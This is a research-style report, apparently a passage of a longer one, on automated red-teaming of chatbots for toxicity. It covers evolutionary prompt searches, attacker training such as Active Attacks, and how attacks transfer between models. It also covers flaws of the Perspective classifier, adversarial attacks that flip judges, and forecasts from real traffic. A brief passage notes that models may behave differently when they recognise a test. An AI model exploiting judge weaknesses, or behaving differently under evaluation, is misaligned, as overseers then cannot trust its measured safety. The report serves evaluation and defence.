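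Shelar and Desell then pooled 21 ToxSearch-S searches and looked at the ten species with the highest peaks, which ranged from about 0.42 to 0.69. The same dominant theme rarely appeared in more than one search, even though every search used the same model and the same seeds. This can be consistent with the steady ranking of categories in EvoTox, because those categories are much broader. Two searches could both find racist content through quite different subjects. One search therefore gives an incomplete list of a model's weak topics, and some of the top themes may rank high because of a lucky response.

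### Why variety might help prompts carry over

A varied collection is less likely to become useless all at once. Suppose each weakness found on the source model has a 20 per cent chance of also existing on a target model, independently of the others. If a collection covers *m* different weaknesses, the chance that at least one carries over is

1 − 0.8ᵐ

The chance that at least one prompt carries over is 89 per cent for ten different weaknesses, but only about 20 per cent for ten versions of one weakness, because those versions succeed or fail together. Real weaknesses are unlikely to be independent, so the true advantage of variety would be smaller. Variety also doesn't change the expected share of prompts that carry over, which is 20 per cent in both collections.

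It is unknown whether ToxSearch-S benefits from its variety in this way. Shelar lists tests on other target models and other classifiers as future work. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) is more encouraging. It trains several attacking models to specialise in different styles and categories of risk, and reports attacks that are more varied and more effective against a wide range of models. But a method can succeed on many models by generating new attacks for each one, so this result alone does not show that varied prompts still work when replayed on another model.

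### Training on some prompts and testing on others

In 2019, one team published universal triggers, short strings meant to cause the same kind of failure when added to many different inputs. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) counts these triggers among the early methods that revealed systematic weaknesses but needed a lot of human effort and covered few kinds of failure.

In a different test of how far a finding extends, Yun and colleagues trained a model to refuse the prompts that one attacking program had found, then attacked it with prompts from several programs. The training should protect the model against prompts it had never seen if successful prompts exploit broader weaknesses, but it would give little such protection if each prompt exploits a separate quirk.

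The attacking programs used reinforcement learning against four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each response was harmful, so these results cover harmful content in general as well as insults. The table gives the average share of attacks that the models withstood.

| Source of the training prompts | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.6% |
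| REINFORCE | 81.5% |
| PPO with a reward for novelty | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

REINFORCE and PPO are standard ways to train a model with rewards. GFlowNet is meant to produce many different high-scoring prompts instead of concentrating on the best one, but Yun and colleagues found that it still tended to settle on a few easy subjects, such as requests for private information.

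Active Attacks deals with this by regularly training the model under attack to refuse the prompts found so far, and resetting the attacking model each time. The old prompts no longer earn a reward, so the attacking model has to search for different ones. These steps added only 6 per cent to the training time.

The variety of the Active Attacks prompts made a large difference when each set of prompts was tested on a model trained on the other. After a model had trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts, 31.28 per cent of the prompts from Active Attacks still worked on it. After a model had trained on prompts from Active Attacks, only 0.07 per cent of the ordinary GFlowNet prompts worked. These are success rates for two different attacks on two differently trained models, although the abstract presents them as an improvement from 0.07 to 31.28 per cent. They suggest that the Active Attacks collection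 covered nearly everything in the ordinary one and much that the ordinary one lacked.

These are this report's strongest results for the claim that the prompts found reveal something beyond their own wording, but they have two weaknesses as evidence about new topics. The attacking programs had much in common, so the model may have learned to recognise their typical style. A model that refuses every request would also withstand every attack, so interpreting these figures requires a test of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

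*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses a similar design and includes Rainbow Teaming among the methods it compares, which brings the test closer to evolutionary search. Each method supplies 1,024 prompts, and each prompt's score is its average over five responses. A prompt succeeds only if that average exceeds 0.5, so a single lucky response is less likely to decide the outcome. The paper also counts the distinct groups among the successful prompts, so that a method does not appear broad when it has found the same weakness repeatedly.

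Neither the EvoTox team nor the ToxSearch team has run such a test with its evolved prompts. Corbo and colleagues suggest that developers could retrain a model on examples from its weak categories, but did not try it. Training the model to refuse would suit many of the HarmfulQA questions but not the soup prompt, because a user who asks for a soup review should get a polite one. A test of retraining against toxicity would therefore have to measure both the toxicity of replies to new prompts and how often the model still answers reasonable requests.

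## Human ratings and changes of toxicity classifier

Tests that run the prompts on new models or reword them usually keep the toxicity classifier used in the original search. EvoTox and ToxSearch both use Perspective, so prompts selected because of its recurring errors can pass both tests. Human raters or a second classifier can expose those errors.

### The expert ratings of EvoTox's responses

Corbo and colleagues asked 30 psychologists and psychotherapists to rate the toxicity of responses from the evolutionary searches. The researchers drew 30 evolved prompts at random from the last generations of all the searches, traced each one back to its seed prompt, and retrieved the stored responses to both. They split these 60 responses between two surveys with 15 raters each. The raters saw the responses in random order and scored each one from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic), for a total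 of 900 ratings.

Human ratings averaged 4.5 for responses to evolved prompts and 1.6 for responses to seeds. The effect size *Â* was 0.99, with a p-value of 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The test probably used averages instead of the 900 separate ratings, which would overlap more. Comparing 30 averages with 30 others gives a p-value of about this size when the two groups hardly overlap.

The raters agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 in one survey and 0.43 in the other. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

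κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of rater pairs who gave a text the same rating, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance agreement were 0.30, a kappa of 0.42 would mean that two raters gave the same rating 59 per cent of the time. Kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same level of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Since the two groups of texts were so far apart, much of the disagreement was probably about degree.

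The study is good evidence that EvoTox's results are not mainly classifier errors. The 30 evolved responses had a mean rating of 4.5, so at most four could have averaged 1, even if every rater had given all the others a 5. The responses were also drawn at random, whereas hand-picked examples would have been weak evidence about the rest.

Experts rated the responses as much more toxic than Perspective's scores would suggest. EvoTox's preliminary searches levelled off at an average score of about 0.35, yet experts placed a random sample of 60 final responses between "very" and "extremely" toxic. Corbo and colleagues do not report Perspective's scores for that sample, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, text with a moderate score can evidently be very offensive, and a tester who ignored everything below 0.5 might discard responses that most people would find appalling.

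### Limits of the expert study

Corbo and colleagues chose only Western European raters to reduce cultural variation in the ratings, and they do not generalise their results to other cultures. The published survey question does not define toxicity, so some raters may have marked a response as toxic because it was dangerous or prejudiced, even if its tone was civil.

The experts rated the same stored responses that the prompts' search scores were based on. Their ratings therefore confirm that those responses were toxic, but do not measure how often the prompts produce toxic responses.

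Thirty evolved responses are also too few to compare the four source models. None of them came from a target model in a replay, and the experts might rate responses from replays quite differently.

The experts compared EvoTox's evolved responses only with responses to seed prompts, although the paper's introduction says human raters found the evolved responses more toxic than those from the baseline methods. The experts didn't rate responses to AutoDAN or the jailbreak templates, so EvoTox's lead over those methods was measured only with Perspective. ToxSearch has no human ratings, but Shelar and Desell propose a calibrated group of several evaluators as future work.

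### What Perspective's score measures

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues identify several faults in its design, including the labels on its training data. The public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but the instructions let annotators label it toxic if either applied. The classifier therefore learned a broader concept of toxicity than the definition its users quote.

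Researchers also disagree about what a toxicity score means. According to *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a set of safety tests for language models, a score of 0.7 means that seven in ten human moderators would consider the text toxic. Corbo and colleagues, citing an earlier paper, treat the score as a calibrated level of confidence. Hartmann and colleagues object that it does not correspond to any real-world quantity, whether the prevalence of toxicity, its severity or the share of annotators who agree. They cite Jigsaw's technical documentation, which describes scores normalised to a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic.

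Few real collections are half toxic. Even if a score *s* were exactly right for an even split, the probability of toxicity in a collection with a toxic share π would be

*s* × π ÷ (*s* × π + (1 − *s*) × (1 − π))

If 5 per cent of the texts are toxic, a Perspective score of 0.7 converts to a probability of about 11 per cent that a text is toxic. The conversion also changes the size of percentage falls. A drop in one response's score from 0.34 to 0.24 is a fall of 29 per cent on Perspective's scale and 38 per cent after conversion. The falls of 30 to 54 per cent in the ToxSearch replay are falls in the score, and no fixed rate converts them into falls in toxicity.

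Studies also differ in the score at which they count a text as toxic. *Optimus* (2025), a method for fine-tuning chatbots without making them toxic, uses a threshold of 0.5, while *ModelCitizens* (2025), a study of how communities judge online harm, uses 0.7. The highest search score among ToxSearch's 437 elite prompts was 0.603, so at a threshold of 0.7 the searches would have found no toxic responses.

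### What each fault does to a search

The scale can also affect a search while it is running. The plain version of EvoTox is largely unaffected because it only compares scores with one another, so stretching all six attributes in the same way would not change its winners. The other versions depend on the scale because they all show the prompt generator the parent's score, and those with the discount also halve scores above 0.35 during selection. ToxSearch depends on it too, because its threshold for elite prompts is 70 per cent of the best score.

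Perspective scores a text without information about the conversation, the speaker or the target. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it labelled replies to hate speech as hateful, flagged slurs that a community had reclaimed, and missed hatred that is recognisable only with background knowledge. EvoTox and ToxSearch send Perspective only the model's response, so an insult gets the same score whether a villain says it in a play the user requested or the model directs it at the user.

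When the classifier wrongly scores harmless text as toxic, the search moves towards such text, but human raters can catch these errors afterwards. Toxicity that the classifier misses is harder to recover. A prompt that produces politely worded prejudice may get a low score, and the program then drops it. Raters who see only the final collection cannot catch this error, so testers would also have to give them a sample of the rejected responses.

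In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences scored as toxic simply because they named an identity. Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content and African-American English. This bias may have inflated the share of racist and homophobic rewrites among those EvoTox selected. The expert ratings could help settle whether it did if Corbo and colleagues broke them down by category.

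**The first 501 characters.** Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, about 80 English words, and its published documentation omits this limit. Chatbots often write several times as much. For long responses, a search therefore maximises

*c*(first 501 characters of *y*)

instead of *c*(*y*). A reply that opens with a polite warning and becomes abusive in the third paragraph scores low. In a replay, a model that begins with a long preamble can look safer than one that answers at once, even if both go on to write the same insults. Splitting each response into short passages and scoring them all would fix this, at the cost of more requests. It may also explain part of the gap between Perspective's moderate scores and the experts' high ratings, if the experts read the responses in full.

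Jigsaw updated the toxicity classifier without version numbers or a complete record of changes. An EvoTox search takes about ten minutes, so an update is unlikely to happen during one. But the whole experiment needed 220,000 responses, which at ten seconds each is about 25 days of computing. The classifier could have changed between searches that were run weeks apart and then compared. Such a change could also explain why ToxSearch's earlier and later peaks differ, although chance could too.

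Developers including Google and DeepMind have used Perspective to remove text from training data. A model trained on the remaining text may have learned fewer of the insults that Perspective flags and more of the prejudice that it misses. A search guided by Perspective would then concentrate on the faults that filtering had already reduced, and a low score would overstate how well the filtering had worked.

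### The same texts scored again

The effect of retraining is clearest when the texts stay the same. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) tested this on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The dataset's creators had scored the prompts and continuations with Perspective by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them with Perspective in February 2023.

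| | Scores from 2020 | Scores from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49 per cent drop in the number of toxic prompts, although the counts in their table give 46 per cent. Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

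Many of the changes look like improvements. The score for the beginning of a sentence defining arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for several prompts with obscene words rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5. A search guided by the 2020 version could have collected prompts that make a model write about arthropods, and every re-test with that version would have rated the output as toxic again.

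Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the toxicity results in HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of a model's continuations that Perspective classes as toxic. The values changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. The least toxic models hardly moved. HELM was only about six months old, but its older results were no longer comparable with its newer ones.

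When Pozzobon and colleagues used an updated classifier to rescore text from one recently published method of reducing toxicity, the average of each prompt's highest toxicity score fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. This relative fall of 29 per cent is almost as large as ToxSearch's fall between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen. If one team scores the source model's responses and another scores a target model's responses two years later, an update to the classifier in between can by itself make toxicity seem to transfer less well than it does.

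Rescoring a fixed control set of texts can reveal changes in the toxicity classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark operators do this whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the operators need to rescore all the earlier models too.

### The closure and the candidates to replace it

Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for larger quotas in February and will not offer direct help with migration. After the closure, nobody will be able to reproduce EvoTox's or ToxSearch's scores with Perspective. Other teams can still run the searches, but they will need another scoring method. If their results differ, the cause could be the model, random variation in the search or the new scoring method.

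Hartmann and colleagues assess several possible replacements, and *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of content moderation in specialised fields, describes a further one from Microsoft.

| Judge | What it offers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | An open classifier with scores for insults, threats and obscenity | Trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Free scores in 13 fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
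| Azure AI Content Safety | Risk categories with severity levels | Another service under one company's control |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models that take a definition of harm as part of the prompt | The definition can change with every tester |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets their requirements for both reproducibility and validity. They advise researchers to use human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers alongside them. Unlike with Perspective, a tester can keep a copy of an open model and run the same version years later.

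Detoxify is the easiest replacement to adopt but a poor choice for checking Perspective. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent, and its training data makes it likely to share other errors with Perspective. Agreement between the two is therefore little evidence that Perspective's scores are correct.

How often two classifiers agree cannot be worked out from their published accuracy figures. *Optimus* reports an average F1 score of 70 per cent for Perspective and 74.5 per cent for OpenAI's tool. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a classifier finds with the share of the texts it flags that are toxic. The developers' own classifiers, based on a language model, did better. But two classifiers that each judge 75 per cent of texts correctly could agree on anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent of them, depending on whether they make the same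 mistakes.

A comparison in *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) shows that toxicity classifiers can make different mistakes. Perspective classed all nine toxic test sentences as toxic, while two other classifiers often scored them wrongly. Nine sentences are far too few to rank classifiers, and none came from an evolutionary search.

General-purpose language models can also judge toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which uses models' own judgments to make their output less toxic, reports that versions trained to follow instructions detect toxic sentences better than the base models do. But a model used as a judge may share the source model's blind spots, especially if both come from the same family.

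### How judges perform on text that another judge selected

An ordinary accuracy test can be misleading here, because a search does not produce ordinary text. It keeps the responses that one judge scored highest, which include that judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 harmless responses is

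1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 per cent

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on text selected in this way, but for harmful help instead of toxicity. The team attacked four open models with five methods, used one automatic judge to select apparently successful responses, and collected human labels for them. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of 2,746 of those responses, did only slightly better than chance on average.

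These judges may still be useful on everyday text. The first judge had already rejected most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the test contained mainly the difficult part of the data. A search also produces such difficult cases. Toxicity may be easier to judge than harmful help, since an insult is often visible in the wording. EvoTox's expert ratings suggest that Perspective made fewer false alarms on evolved responses than the judge in this experiment made on jailbreak responses.

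When human labels are available for a sample of flagged responses, a tester can correct the headline rate:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flagged responses that people confirm

If a judge flags 60 per cent of the responses and people confirm half of a random sample of those, the corrected rate is 30 per cent. This correction removes false alarms but ignores harmful responses that the judge missed. The share that people confirm also varies between attacks and models, so a correction calculated on the source model may be wrong for a target model.

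Differences in writing style can cause a similar problem. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of the output raised the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Models also differ in style, so a target model could appear safer in a replay only because the judge misses more harmful responses written in its style. Rating a sample of responses by hand from every model, not just the source model, would reveal this.

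Deliberate attacks can make toxicity classifiers mislabel many texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, trained open classifiers that labelled 78 to 86 per cent of ordinary test texts correctly. A program with access to the classifiers' inner workings then replaced words to try to flip the label, and succeeded on 33 to 69 per cent of the texts, depending on the classifier. The paper also reports accuracy close to zero on altered text, but this figure appears to cover only the texts on which the attack had succeeded, so the success rates are more informative.

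EvoTox and ToxSearch optimize against Perspective much less strongly, because they rewrite the prompt, have no direct control over the words of the response, and use only Perspective's scores. Each altered text was also meant to fool one classifier, and the experiment does not show whether a second one would have flagged it.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the parts of each network that the attack exploited most. Classifiers built on the same type of network had the same weakest component, even when their training data differed. Two judges with the same design may therefore share weaknesses, which is a reason to choose a second judge that differs from the first in design as well as training data.

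### Linking old scores to a new judge

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study the tool after it closes. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and recorded the time of each one, since Perspective provides no version number. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to fetch from the original datasets.

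A tester could use the archive to convert between scales. The first step is to score the same texts with the new classifier. Then, for each new score *u*, the tester calculates

*m*(*u*) = average Perspective score of the archived texts that the new classifier scores at *u*

If texts with a new score of 0.80 have an average Perspective score of 0.34, a later response that scores 0.80 converts to roughly 0.34 on the Perspective scale. The conversion works for averages over many texts but not for maximums. Because *m*(*u*) is an average, converted scores are less spread out than real Perspective scores, and a converted maximum would tend to be too low to compare fairly with ToxSearch's maximum of 0.603.

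The archive is also an imperfect match for these searches. About a third of its records are online comments from a single collection, and it does not list the responses from either search. A conversion based on comments may fail on chatbot responses, which are longer and tidier. The archive does include ToxicChat, whose 9,718 records from real conversations between users and AI systems could be used to check the conversion. EvoTox's score needs a further workaround because it is the highest of six attribute scores, and the archive lacks one of them, sexually explicit content.

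Converting scores to Perspective's scale also carries over Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend the archive only for comparisons with past results. The most useful addition for EvoTox and ToxSearch would be a few thousand of their own stored responses, scored by both Perspective and an open classifier, with human ratings for a random sample. The Perspective scores have to be collected by 31 December.

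## What records of real use can show

Human raters can confirm that a response is toxic, but their ratings don't show how often users receive similar responses, which depends largely on what people write to chatbots. Corbo and colleagues used a survey and an automatic test to check how natural EvoTox's prompts are.

### How natural the evolved prompts are

The 81 participants came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and nearly all had good English. They all saw the same 60 pairs of prompts and judged which prompt in each pair was more fluent, meaning easier to read and understand. The prompts came from EvoTox, its HarmfulQA seeds, the existing jailbreak templates and AutoDAN, with ten pairs for each combination of two sources. A score of 1 means the first prompt was much more fluent, 0.5 slightly more fluent, 0 equally fluent and −1 much less fluent.

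| Comparison | Average score | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved prompts against jailbreak templates | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Evolved prompts against AutoDAN | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Evolved prompts against seeds | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Seeds against jailbreak templates | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Seeds against AutoDAN | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Evolved prompts were slightly more fluent than jailbreak templates and slightly less fluent than the seeds. All the differences in the table are statistically significant, but the raters agreed only slightly when a pair included an evolved prompt. Each average also depends on ten pairs, so a different ten could easily change the smaller gaps.

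Raters found AutoDAN's prompts almost as easy to read as EvoTox's, which suggests that fluency is a poor measure of realism. AutoDAN's jailbreaks typically ask the model to play a character without restrictions, which few people do when they want help with everyday tasks.

The automatic test measured perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a text. If the model gives the *N* words or word pieces of a prompt the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

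perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*_N)^(1/*N*)

Corbo and colleagues measured the prompts' perplexity, or how unpredictable their words are, using a simple model trained on English novels to predict each word from the previous four. If every word in a prompt had a probability of one in fifty, the prompt's perplexity would be 50. The evolved prompts' average perplexity was about the same as that of the seeds and significantly lower than that of AdvBench, the jailbreak templates and AutoDAN.

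Novels are an odd standard for chatbot messages, though. People send chatbots fragments, typing errors and pasted code, all of which would have high perplexity under a model trained on novels. Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) covers about 100,000 conversations from *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In 3 per cent of them, the user sent only a single greeting. A well-formed question could have low perplexity and still be unlike most of what people type.

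A fluent prompt can also be extremely rare. Most sentences in a novel are fluent, and most of them appear nowhere else.

The seeds aren't a sample of users' questions either. One HarmfulQA question is about how number theory could help someone get into restricted computer networks. In a random sample of real prompts, requests would appear roughly as often as users make them, but HarmfulQA includes each question once. EvoTox's rewriting probably makes the questions even less like what users ordinarily ask.

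None of the studies described here has compared evolved toxicity prompts with real conversations, so we don't know how often people send such prompts. Corbo and colleagues compared their prompts with test datasets and jailbreaks, but not with a chat log.

### Ordinary users and people who want toxic text

How often people write a prompt matters most for users who aren't looking for a toxic reply, such as someone who asks for help with a complaint letter and gets insulted. For these users, a finding carries over if the prompts they already write get similar toxic replies.

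Someone who wants abusive messages to send to a classmate can search by hand, trying a prompt, reading the reply and rewording the prompt. They can also copy a prompt that worked for somebody else. *WildChat* contains jailbreak prompts that users reused, and the most successful of these worked 71 per cent of the time.

Past frequency is a weak guide to how often people who want toxic output will use an evolved prompt, because a prompt that nobody has sent before could become common among them as soon as someone posts it online. The relevant tests for these users are replaying the evolved prompts, which corresponds to copying a published prompt, and re-running the search, which corresponds to looking for a new one.

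*ShareChat* (2025) studied conversations from several chatbot platforms and compared the average toxicity of the user's messages in each conversation with that of the chatbot's responses. On every platform it measured, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic responses. Either could cause the other, since a user may ask for insults, provoke them or react angrily to a rude reply. But some users clearly see far more toxic text than others, so an average over all users describes neither group well.

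### How often users would meet toxic responses

The earlier formula for the average toxicity that users meet needs the frequency of every single prompt, which nobody can measure. Grouping prompts into kinds makes it more practical:

rate of toxic responses = sum, over all kinds of prompt, of (share of prompts that are of this kind × share of their responses that are toxic)

A search provides evidence about only the second factor, which varies with the kind of prompt. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found that creative tasks, such as writing stories or dialogues, drew more toxic responses than requests for information.

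The numbers in this example are invented:

| Kind of prompt | Share of all prompts | Toxic responses per 100,000 prompts of this kind | Contribution per 100,000 prompts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Stories and dialogues | 19% | 100 | 19 |
| Attempts to provoke the chatbot | 0.9% | 3,000 | 27 |
| Prompts like the evolved ones | 0.1% | 20,000 | 20 |
| Total | 100% | | 70 |

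Prompts like the evolved ones cause 29 per cent of the toxic responses here, although they make up only one prompt in a thousand. If they were one in 100,000, they would cause 0.2 toxic responses instead of 20, less than half a per cent of the total. The search would have produced the same results in both cases.

A search score alone is not enough to estimate even the second factor, because that factor is an average over all prompts of one kind, and close variants of an evolved prompt tend to score lower than the prompt itself.

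### What it would mean to find no match

Suppose a team checks 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing that resembles an evolved prompt. Such prompts could still occur, because a rare event can easily be absent from a sample. If their true share is *f*, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the team sets this chance to 5 per cent:

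1. (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For a small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so *f* is about 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 100,000 conversations, the limit is 3 per 100,000, or 0.003 per cent. Sheahan and Carroll give the equivalent result that an event with a true rate of 0.003 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

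On a service that handles a billion prompts a day, 3 per 100,000 would be 30,000 prompts a day, so finding no match would not show that nobody sends these prompts. It would still limit their importance. If 20 per cent of the responses to them were toxic, they would add at most 0.6 toxic responses per 100,000 prompts, under 1 per cent of the total in the invented example.

The calculation assumes that the team recognises every match. If it recognises only half, the limit doubles to 6 per 100,000. A search for identical wording would be far too strict, because even ordinary long messages rarely have an exact match. The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. A hundred thousand messages from 500 heavy users would be much weaker evidence than the same number from different people.

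### Toxicity in public chat logs

WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed. *ShareChat* compares its own toxicity rates with those WildChat's creators reported for WildChat and for LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. The figures come from OpenAI's moderation tool.

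| Collection | User messages flagged | Chatbot responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |

These differences are approximate. The WildChat paper calculated the LMSYS-Chat-1M rates from a random sample of 1,000 examples. If each example contributed one user message, the margin of error around 3.08 per cent would be about one percentage point, so ShareChat's 2.9 per cent would be indistinguishable from it. The moderation tool also covers more than rudeness, so some flagged responses may be polite.

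WildChat and ShareChat also used Detoxify and counted a message as toxic if it scored above 0.1. The STARE replay used the same classifier but required a score above 0.5. Comparing rates from these studies would first require rescoring the texts with a single threshold.

Classifiers may also miss toxicity in this kind of text. *ToxicChat* (2023) built a test set from real conversations between users and a chatbot and found that existing toxicity detectors performed poorly on it, especially on jailbreaks. The detectors had been trained on text that differed from what people write to chatbots.

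Consent affects who is in the logs. Sheahan and Carroll point out that chats people volunteer to share may underrepresent sensitive uses. That would probably lower the toxicity rate. But free access may attract people who want to test what a model will say, which would probably raise the rate. WildChat alone can't show which effect is larger.

### Developers' evaluations on real traffic

AI developers have much newer logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave before releasing it. The method has four steps:

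1. Take a random real conversation and cut it off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use another language model to check the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.
4. After release, apply the same check to real responses and compare the rates.

The categories closest to toxicity are harassment and hate. Harassment means abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at a person or group, and hate covers attacks on protected groups. The table compares rates in real use with rates on a set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI collected from conversations that had made earlier models fail. Rates for real use are per 100,000 responses, and rates for difficult prompts are percentages of responses.

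| Model | Harassment, real use | Harassment, difficult prompts | Hate, real use | Hate, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.0 | 24.1% | 11.4 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.4 | 29.4% | 38.0 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 19.0% | 17.8 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.4 | 21.0% | 39.0 | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 produced harassment in 21 per cent of its responses to difficult prompts but in 0.063 per cent of its responses in real use, a ratio of about 330. The ratio ranges from about 120 for hate on GPT-5.2 to about 1,000 for hate on GPT-5, so no fixed factor converts one rate into the other.

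Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, both failure rates on difficult prompts fell, but in real use the harassment rate doubled and the hate rate more than tripled. A developer who looked only at the difficult prompts would have concluded that the newer model was less abusive. Testing only with a library of evolved prompts could lead to the same mistake.

The models may not have caused all of the increase. Williams and colleagues note that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods.

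Forecasts from simulated conversations got the direction of change right for 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from the difficult prompts got it right for 7. The forecast rates were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000, which was 42 per cent too low, and 25.1 of hate, which was 36 per cent too low. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

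These rates are far below those in the public logs. The nine kinds of disallowed content in the comparison add up to 274 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, so at most 0.27 per cent of responses fell into any of these categories. In the public collections, the moderation tool flagged between 3.2 and 5.2 per cent of chatbot responses. Newer models may well be less toxic, but the users and the method of detection also changed, and the figures don't separate these causes.

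### Who is missing from the traffic

Williams and colleagues included only users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and all use through the programming interface, which other companies use to build products. People who want toxic text may prefer some of these excluded kinds of use, and the published rates would then understate how often the models produce it.

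Because outsiders can't check the private conversations, Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could replace them. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates in those responses with the rates in real traffic. For 95 per cent of the predictions, the two rates differed by a factor of 11 or less. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

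An error of that size would still let researchers distinguish a weakness that affects one response in a thousand from one that affects one in a million, but not judge whether an update made a model 30 per cent less toxic. WildChat is also two to three years old, and it provides little evidence about long quarrels because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

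Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so another advantage of real conversations is that they seldom look like one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests or ordinary use, it classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent in every group of conventional evaluations. Running the same check on evolved prompts would test their realism more strictly than asking people whether the prompts are easy to read.

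Developers can also search their logs directly for failures. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, which were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This approach suits a definition of toxicity that includes driving people away from a discussion, although it would miss insults that the user enjoys. It can't give an overall rate because it selects unhappy conversations, but every failure it finds happened to a real user.

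### Forecasting rare responses from small tests

A random sample of conversations may be too small to include the worst responses. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) addresses this problem for very simple outputs. Later methods apply to whole responses, though their experiments cover failures other than toxicity.

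Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each prompt in a random sample produces the unwanted behaviour, then look at how this probability rises among the worst prompts. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. In many of their tests, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrank by roughly the same factor each time *n* grew tenfold, which makes it possible to extrapolate beyond the sample.

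In an invented example, a team tests 1,000 prompts and measures the first two rows. The value of −ln *Q* falls by a third between them, and the team assumes that it will keep falling by a third.

| One prompt in | Probability of a toxic response, *Q* | −ln *Q* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 6.91 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 4.61 | Measured |
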